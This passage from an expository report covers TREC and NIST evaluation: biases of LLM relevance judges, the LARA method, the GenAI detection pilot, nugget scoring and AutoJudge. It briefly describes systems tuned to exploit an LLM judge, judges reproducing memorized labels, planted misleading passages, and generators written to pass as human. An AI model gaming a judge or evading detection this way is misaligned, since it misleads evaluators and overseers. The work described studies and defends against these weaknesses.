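Suppose the same topic has ten relevant documents, and the key misses two of them and wrongly lists two others. An older system has six relevant documents in its top ten, one of which is missing from the key, and a newer system has nine. Neither system returns the wrongly listed documents. The older system scores 0.5. The newer one scores 0.8 if it found one of the documents the key missed, and 0.7 if it found both. The newer system still scores higher in both cases, although the key is wrong about four documents.

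Now suppose the older system uses the same LLM as the judge. All six of its relevant documents are in the key, and it also returns the two that the key wrongly lists. It scores 0.8, which matches or beats the newer system. The ceiling is the same, but the older system and the key now make the same mistakes, which is the strongest reason to treat an LLM's errors differently from a person's.

Clarke and Dietz cite evidence from Balog and colleagues that LLM judges have a substantial bias toward search systems that use LLMs to rank documents. According to *Judging with Personality and Confidence* (2026), the same work found no systematic bias against AI-generated text, so the bias seems to come more from LLM judges and rankers assessing relevance in similar ways than from a general preference for or against machine writing.

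In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and Zuccon (2026) found that LLMs consistently gave high grades to passages that did not meet the searcher's need, often with high confidence. UMBRELA was also lenient, but leniency alone need not change the order of systems. The grades also depended on a passage's length and on superficial word matches, which can change the order because some systems return more of such passages than others. This bias resembles the one toward title words that Soboroff and his colleagues had found in shallow pools.

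*Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) reports a similar pattern across topics. In two years of TREC's Deep Learning track, LLMs and people disagreed most about certain kinds of query, such as requests for definitions, policy questions and ambiguously worded queries. Adding more topics of the same kinds wouldn't average these errors away.

Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026), in *LLMs as Assessors*, checked whether LLMs were right for the right reasons. They used a Wikipedia collection in which assessors had highlighted the relevant passages of each document. Llama 3.1 8B recognized 90 percent of the relevant documents in the 2009 data but rejected only 30 percent of the highly ranked nonrelevant ones. GPT-4o-mini rejected 81 percent of the nonrelevant documents but missed 43 percent of the relevant ones. When asked to mark the useful text, Llama highlighted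 more than half of the document in four cases out of five. Unlike earlier researchers, Saha and colleagues found only a weak link between Llama's false alarms and matching words. Both models are small and far behind the best of 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to how a current model would do. Still, they erred in opposite directions, which is a good reason to check any judge against people before using it.

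Whether LLM judgments are good enough also depends on the measure. *NormasTCU* (2026), which introduces a test collection in Brazilian Portuguese, found LLM judges too generous. Their judgments were still usable for ranking systems by measures that give more credit for relevant documents near the top of the list, but inadequate for measures that only count the relevant documents in the top ten. *NormasTCU* suggests LLM judgments as a fallback when a project can afford only one human annotator.

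Some researchers have taken literally the idea that judging and ranking are the same task. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tests re-rankers, programs built to reorder search results, as judges and treats possible bias toward other re-rankers as a risk to measure. TREC's 2025 RAG track had a subtask for relevance judgments. NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) list an entry by the track's coordinators that took a majority vote among several versions of UMBRELA.

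### "Super-human" scores

Soboroff extends his theorem beyond search. He writes that when developers report "super-human" performance on a benchmark, it is "actually just measurement error", because a system better than the people who wrote the key would make different decisions from theirs and lose points for it. He makes an exception for tests whose answers don't come from the people taking them, such as standardized exams and complex math problems.

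The exception covers more than he suggests. Although no system can score above the key, a system can validly score above other people measured against the same key. Soboroff says that search evaluations don't make this comparison, but his own Novelty track did, by scoring second assessors as if they were systems. A system that outscored them would have predicted the topic author's choices better than another trained person could.

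The Bing study has the same design. The searchers supplied the answers, and employees, crowd workers and GPT-4 all tried to predict them, so GPT-4's lead over the employees is a real result by Soboroff's own standard. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace TREC's assessors, because they usually write the topics they judge, which puts them in the same position as Bing's searchers.

Whether a document is relevant depends on what a person wanted to know, so relevance can't be checked independently the way the answer to a math problem can. Clarke and Dietz argue for this reason that only people can supply the gold standard, however closely an LLM imitates their judgments.

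### Deciding when to ask a person

Soboroff has also worked on a compromise called LARA, which has people judge the hardest documents and an LLM judge the rest. Takehi, Voorhees, Sakai and Soboroff proposed it in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (2024) and presented it at SIGIR in 2025.

The LLM first estimates the probability that each document is relevant. These estimates are often off, so the documents with estimates near 0.5 may not be the most uncertain ones. If people find that only half of the documents with an estimate of 0.8 are relevant, those are the real toss-ups. LARA therefore uses human judgments to correct the estimates. An assessor judges the document that looks most uncertain, LARA updates the correction using all the judgments so far, and then it picks the next document. When the budget for human judgments runs out, LARA uses the corrected estimates to label the remaining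 documents.

The team tested LARA by hiding most of the human judgments in four old TREC collections. On TREC-8, with 131 systems, they compared it with ordinary pooling using the same number of human judgments. The largest drop is the most places any system fell in the ranking when scored with the key built from fewer human judgments.

| Share of documents judged by people | Pooling: tau | Pooling: largest drop | LARA: tau | LARA: largest drop |
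|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/512 | 0.547 | 95 | 0.845 | 82 |
| 1/64 | 0.699 | 88 | 0.882 | 50 |
| 1/16 | 0.882 | 22 | 0.904 | 20 |
| 1/8 | 0.913 | 19 | 0.925 | 18 |
| 1/2 | 0.982 | 6 | 0.977 | 9 |

Llama 3.1 70B alone reached a tau of 0.788, and one system fell 99 places in a list of 131, so it must have started in the top 32. On TREC-COVID, the same model and prompt did much better, with a tau of 0.950 and a largest drop of 19 places. Without human judgments for comparison, nobody could have predicted which collection the model would do better on.

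LARA helps most when the judging budget is very small. At a budget of 1/64, or about 27 documents per topic, it clearly beats pooling, though one system still drops 50 places in the ranking. At 1/16, the two methods perform similarly. Takehi and colleagues expect LARA to have a larger advantage in real use, because an LLM could also judge documents far below the depth of the original pools.

The method fits the exception in Soboroff's keynote, since the corrected judge uses human judgments on the topics it is judging, which the competing systems don't have. But the correction only adjusts how far to trust the LLM's estimates, so although it can make a lenient judge stricter, it can't distinguish a relevant document from an irrelevant one with the same estimate. LARA also sends assessors only the cases that look uncertain, so they will probably never see a document that the LLM confidently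 gets wrong. Yu and colleagues found that LLM judges are often confident when they overrate a passage.

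## His present part in NIST's generative AI evaluations

As of late 2026, Soboroff leads the Retrieval Group, according to his NIST profile, and chairs the TREC Program Committee, which chooses each year's tracks. His division has probably been renamed. In 2024 the Retrieval Group belonged to NIST's Information Access Division, but Soboroff and Awad (2026), in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, give their division as Technology Test and Evaluation. The mission statement on NIST's *Technology Test and Evaluation Division* page is identical to the one for the Information Access Division on an older page, *Information Technology Laboratory Divisions*. The newer page lists TREC 2026 among the division's events but doesn't list a Retrieval Group.

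Soboroff has worked on generative AI in two NIST programs. He had a small part in NIST GenAI, which tests whether people and software can tell machine-made content from human work. At TREC, he and Hoa Dang coordinate the assessors who judge generated answers.

### The GenAI pilot

Yooyoung Lee leads NIST GenAI. NIST slides from July 2024 list Soboroff as one of three advisers (NIST, 2024). He also co-wrote *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)*, the plan for testing the detectors (Lee, Awad and colleagues, 2024). He isn't one of the results report's six authors, and NIST's program page for 2026 doesn't mention him.

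The pilot was a contest between two kinds of team. Generator teams received a topic and 25 articles and had their systems write a summary meant to pass for a person's. Detector teams received a mixture of human and machine summaries and scored each one from 0 (human) to 1 (machine). Six generator teams and eleven detector teams took part. By the third round, the detectors faced 1,683 summaries, 180 of them written by people.

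The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen machine summary a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A detector that gave every machine summary 0.02 and every human one 0.01 would have a perfect AUC, but its scores, read as probabilities, would suggest that people had written everything. NIST therefore also used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the score and the correct answer (1 for machine, 0 for human). For a machine summary scored at 0.02, the squared difference is (0.02 − 1)² ≈ 0.96, close to the worst possible value of 1.

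*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reports that some generators fooled most detectors, while some detectors caught almost every generator. In the first round, detectors' AUC against summaries by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ranged from below 0.4 to a perfect 1. In the third, one detector scored about 0.997 against 26 sets of machine summaries. Another scored 0.008 against one generator, which means it separated human and machine summaries almost perfectly but had them the wrong way round.

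Iyer and colleagues also conclude that detectors improved from round to round. The evidence for this is weaker, because each round used different summaries and only six of the eleven outside detector teams remained in the third. If the weaker teams dropped out, the average would have risen without any detector improving. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also far behind current models, so the results are weak evidence of how easy it is to detect machine text in 2026.

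According to NIST's *GenAI* page, the 2026 text challenge has a third type of team, which writes prompts for the generators. Some prompts must produce text that is misleading but believable, and detectors must predict what share of the public would believe it. NIST planned a trial run for September and October 2026.

### How TREC scores a generated answer

The main measures in GenAI test whether a text passes for human writing, while those in TREC test whether it answers the question. A ranked list is easy to score once assessors have judged the documents, but generated answers are harder because two systems can express the same facts in different words. TREC therefore scores the facts, using a method developed for complex question answering and summarization.

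In the procedure Soboroff and Awad describe, an assessor lists the nuggets, the facts a good answer should contain, and then checks which of them appear in each system's answer. Systems must also cite a document for every sentence. The assessor checks whether that document is relevant and supports the sentence, which should catch fabricated claims.

Suppose someone asks how street trees affect a city. The assessor decides that a good answer must contain four nuggets: trees cool the streets, soak up rainwater, raise the price of nearby homes, and can crack pavements with their roots. A system gives this answer:

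| Sentence | What the cited document contains | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Trees cool the streets in summer. | The same claim | 1 |
| They soak up rainwater and halve the risk of floods. | The claim about rainwater, but nothing about halving the risk | 0.5 |
| They raise the price of nearby homes. | Advice on pruning | 0 |
| They make walking more pleasant. | No citation | 0 |

The answer contains three of the four nuggets, so its nugget score is 3/4 = 0.75. TREC's RAG track calculates two scores for citations. Weighted precision is the total support divided by the number of citations, or 1.5/3 = 0.5. Weighted recall is the total support divided by the number of sentences, or 1.5/4 = 0.375.

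The RAG track reports the nugget and citation scores separately, so the system gets credit for the claim about house prices even though its citation doesn't support it. Under the procedure Soboroff and Awad describe, assessors match only supported sentences to nuggets, so the nugget score would be at most 2/4.

Neither version checks whether a claim is true. A sentence that repeats an error in its cited document gets full support, while a true sentence gets none if its citation is wrong. Soboroff and Awad acknowledge this and add that shuffling an answer's sentences would not change its score.

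They see cost and reuse as the larger problems. A new text-generating system produces sentences nobody has judged, so researchers can't reuse old judgments as they can with ranked documents.

### Human and automatic scoring in the 2025 RAG track

The retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track was the most popular of TREC's ten tracks in 2025, with 23 participating groups. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. Systems received 105 requests, each two or three sentences long, and had to answer each in at most 400 words, using passages from a large web collection. One request asked about the social impact of sports, including athletes' pay, inclusion, culture and business, and about how equipment, training and mindset affect athletes and a sport's popularity.

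A language model wrote the requests from groups of related search queries. Other models split each request into simpler parts, which people checked and corrected. Assessors then graded passages from 0 to 4 by how many parts they covered. A passage that dealt only with the social impact of sports got a 2, and one that covered four or more parts got a 4.

Accounts differ on how the track produced its nuggets. According to Soboroff and Awad, assessors wrote a short sentence for each relevant document they found, then refined these sentences into nuggets. Upadhyay and colleagues write that several LLMs drafted the nuggets and assessors edited them. The difference matters because an assessor who edits a draft may overlook a fact the models left out.

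The scoring builds on two SIGIR 2025 papers that Soboroff co-wrote about the 2024 track, one on automating nugget evaluation and the other comparing LLM and human judgments of citation support. The main nugget score counts only vital nuggets, the ones a good answer must contain, and only if the answer states them fully.

People assessed only a small part of the track. Assessors chose 22 of the 105 requests according to their own preferences and judged relevance and nuggets for those. They judged citation support for 17 requests, checking only the first citation in each sentence. The track received 76 sets of generated answers, and assessors matched nuggets by hand for 20 of them.

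The track needs both kinds of score because a system can get good citation scores by copying sentences from its sources, whether or not they answer the question. Of those twenty runs, the one with the highest weighted precision for its citations, 0.84, had the worst nugget score, 0.06. The run with the best nugget score, 0.39, had a weighted precision of only 0.36.

Upadhyay and colleagues compared fully human scoring with three versions that gave more of the work to LLMs. Agreement on the nugget score was strongest when people edited the nuggets and a model only matched them to answers, and weakest when models did everything. But the effect on the final ranking was small. The published scores for the twenty runs, which are rounded, give these results, with ties left out:

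| Work done by LLMs | Pairs of runs that changed order, out of 190 |
|---|---|
| Matching nuggets to answers | 14 |
| Matching, and writing the nuggets without human editing | 19 |
| Both of these, and judging relevance | 15 |

All twenty runs also scored higher when GPT-4.1 matched the nuggets than when people did. The assessors' top run rose from 0.39 to 0.48 but fell behind another run, which scored 0.50. Four of the six runs that scored highest with GPT-4.1 weren't among the twenty that people scored in full, so the comparison is of little use for judging the order of the top runs.

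LLMs did much worse on individual judgments. In a separate task, participants submitted relevance grades to be compared with the assessors' grades. The best entry matched the assessors 34 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.21. Two other entries matched 32 percent of the time, with a kappa of about zero, the level of chance. Rankings can still be nearly right because a run's score averages many judgments, and some of the errors cancel.

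Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that automatic scoring can reliably replace human scoring for comparing whole runs. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments* (2024), the UMBRELA study that Soboroff co-wrote, reached a similar conclusion about the 2024 track. The rules he has since set for TREC are more cautious.

### TREC 2026 and AutoJudge

TREC's *Call for Participation* lists seven tracks for 2026, down from ten. TREC reabsorbed its two sister evaluations, TRECVID for video and TAC for language processing.

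| Track | Task |
|---|---|
| AutoJudge (new) | Predict how human assessors will score the systems in other tracks |
| Change Detection (new) | Follow a subject day by day and pick out what is important and new |
| User Simulation (new) | Establish when a simulated searcher is good enough for testing systems |
| Million LLM | Predict which of many language models will answer a question correctly |
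| RAG | Find passages and write answers based on them |
| RAGTIME | Write reports with citations from news in English, Russian, Chinese and Spanish |
| Video Question Answering | Answer questions about videos |

Change Detection addresses the same problem as Soboroff's earlier Filtering and Novelty tracks. AutoJudge and User Simulation are both about how far software can replace people in an evaluation.

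RAGTIME shows why organizers would want such a replacement. In 2025 it used news in four languages, and each assessor knew English and one of the other three. Three people therefore had to judge each topic, which tripled the work and added their disagreements to the answer key. In a footnote to the 2025 report, Soboroff and Awad say they don't expect to find assessors fluent in all four languages.

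AutoJudge uses systems' answers from other tracks before anyone has judged them. Participants build an LLM judge, run it on these answers and submit a predicted ranking of the systems. When the human assessments are ready, the organizers compare the predicted ranking with the one based on those assessments. The coordinators include Laura Dietz and Charles Clarke, who argued in 2024 that LLMs still couldn't replace human assessors.

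TREC Auto-Judge ran a pilot from November 2025 to January 2026 on answers from four TREC 2025 tracks. For the 2026 test, it released answers from two tracks in August and moved the deadline for entries from September 30 to October 14. The human assessments weren't due until after the November conference.

*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) explains how the design deals with known weaknesses of LLM judges, such as memorization. A model that has seen the human judgments in its training data may reproduce them without being a good judge. AutoJudge participants therefore submit their predictions before the judgments exist, and the organizers delay publishing the human rankings. Some leakage is still possible, for example if a track took its topics from search logs that a model had already seen.

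Another weakness is self-preference, a judge's bias toward answers written by a similar model. AutoJudge can reveal this bias because it tests many judges on the same answers. It also measures how well a judge identifies the best systems, the task on which Clarke and Dietz had found that judges agreed least with people.

The organizers can also insert misleading passages into the cited documents to test whether they fool a judge. Participants can submit working software as well as results, so the organizers can run an old judge on new topics or replace its model with a newer one.

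These are improvements on testing a judge with old data, but the answers come from systems whose developers didn't know which judges would score them. A judge could rank those systems accurately and still fail once developers tune their systems to score highly with it, as Clarke's team did with UMBRELA in 2024. Testing for this would require another round in which developers can see the judge and try to exploit it.

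### The rules for 2027

Soboroff signed the call for TREC 2027 track proposals, which were due on September 27, 2026. In the call, TREC describes automatic assessment as "research topics rather than accepted practice", but also as necessary for research on generated text. Track organizers may use automatic measures, including LLM judges, but their proposals must explain how they will validate these measures, and a correlation with past TREC rankings isn't enough.

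That rule excludes the most common evidence for LLM judges, including the main result of the UMBRELA study. The rule follows from Soboroff's argument that a judge can rank today's systems correctly and still fail on better ones. The call doesn't specify what would count as validation, but it reminds organizers that participants expect a proper evaluation and that researchers will use the results in publications for years.

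Every proposal must also include a concrete plan for writing topics and judging relevance "that does not rely on NIST resources". The only reason given for this rule is that NIST can't predict its resources so far ahead. It still tries to provide human assessment for as many tracks as possible. Existing tracks had to apply again under the same conditions.

The two rules are hard to satisfy together. A track that can't pay for assessors would benefit most from an automatic measure, but it usually needs human judgments to validate one, and it can't count on NIST to supply them.
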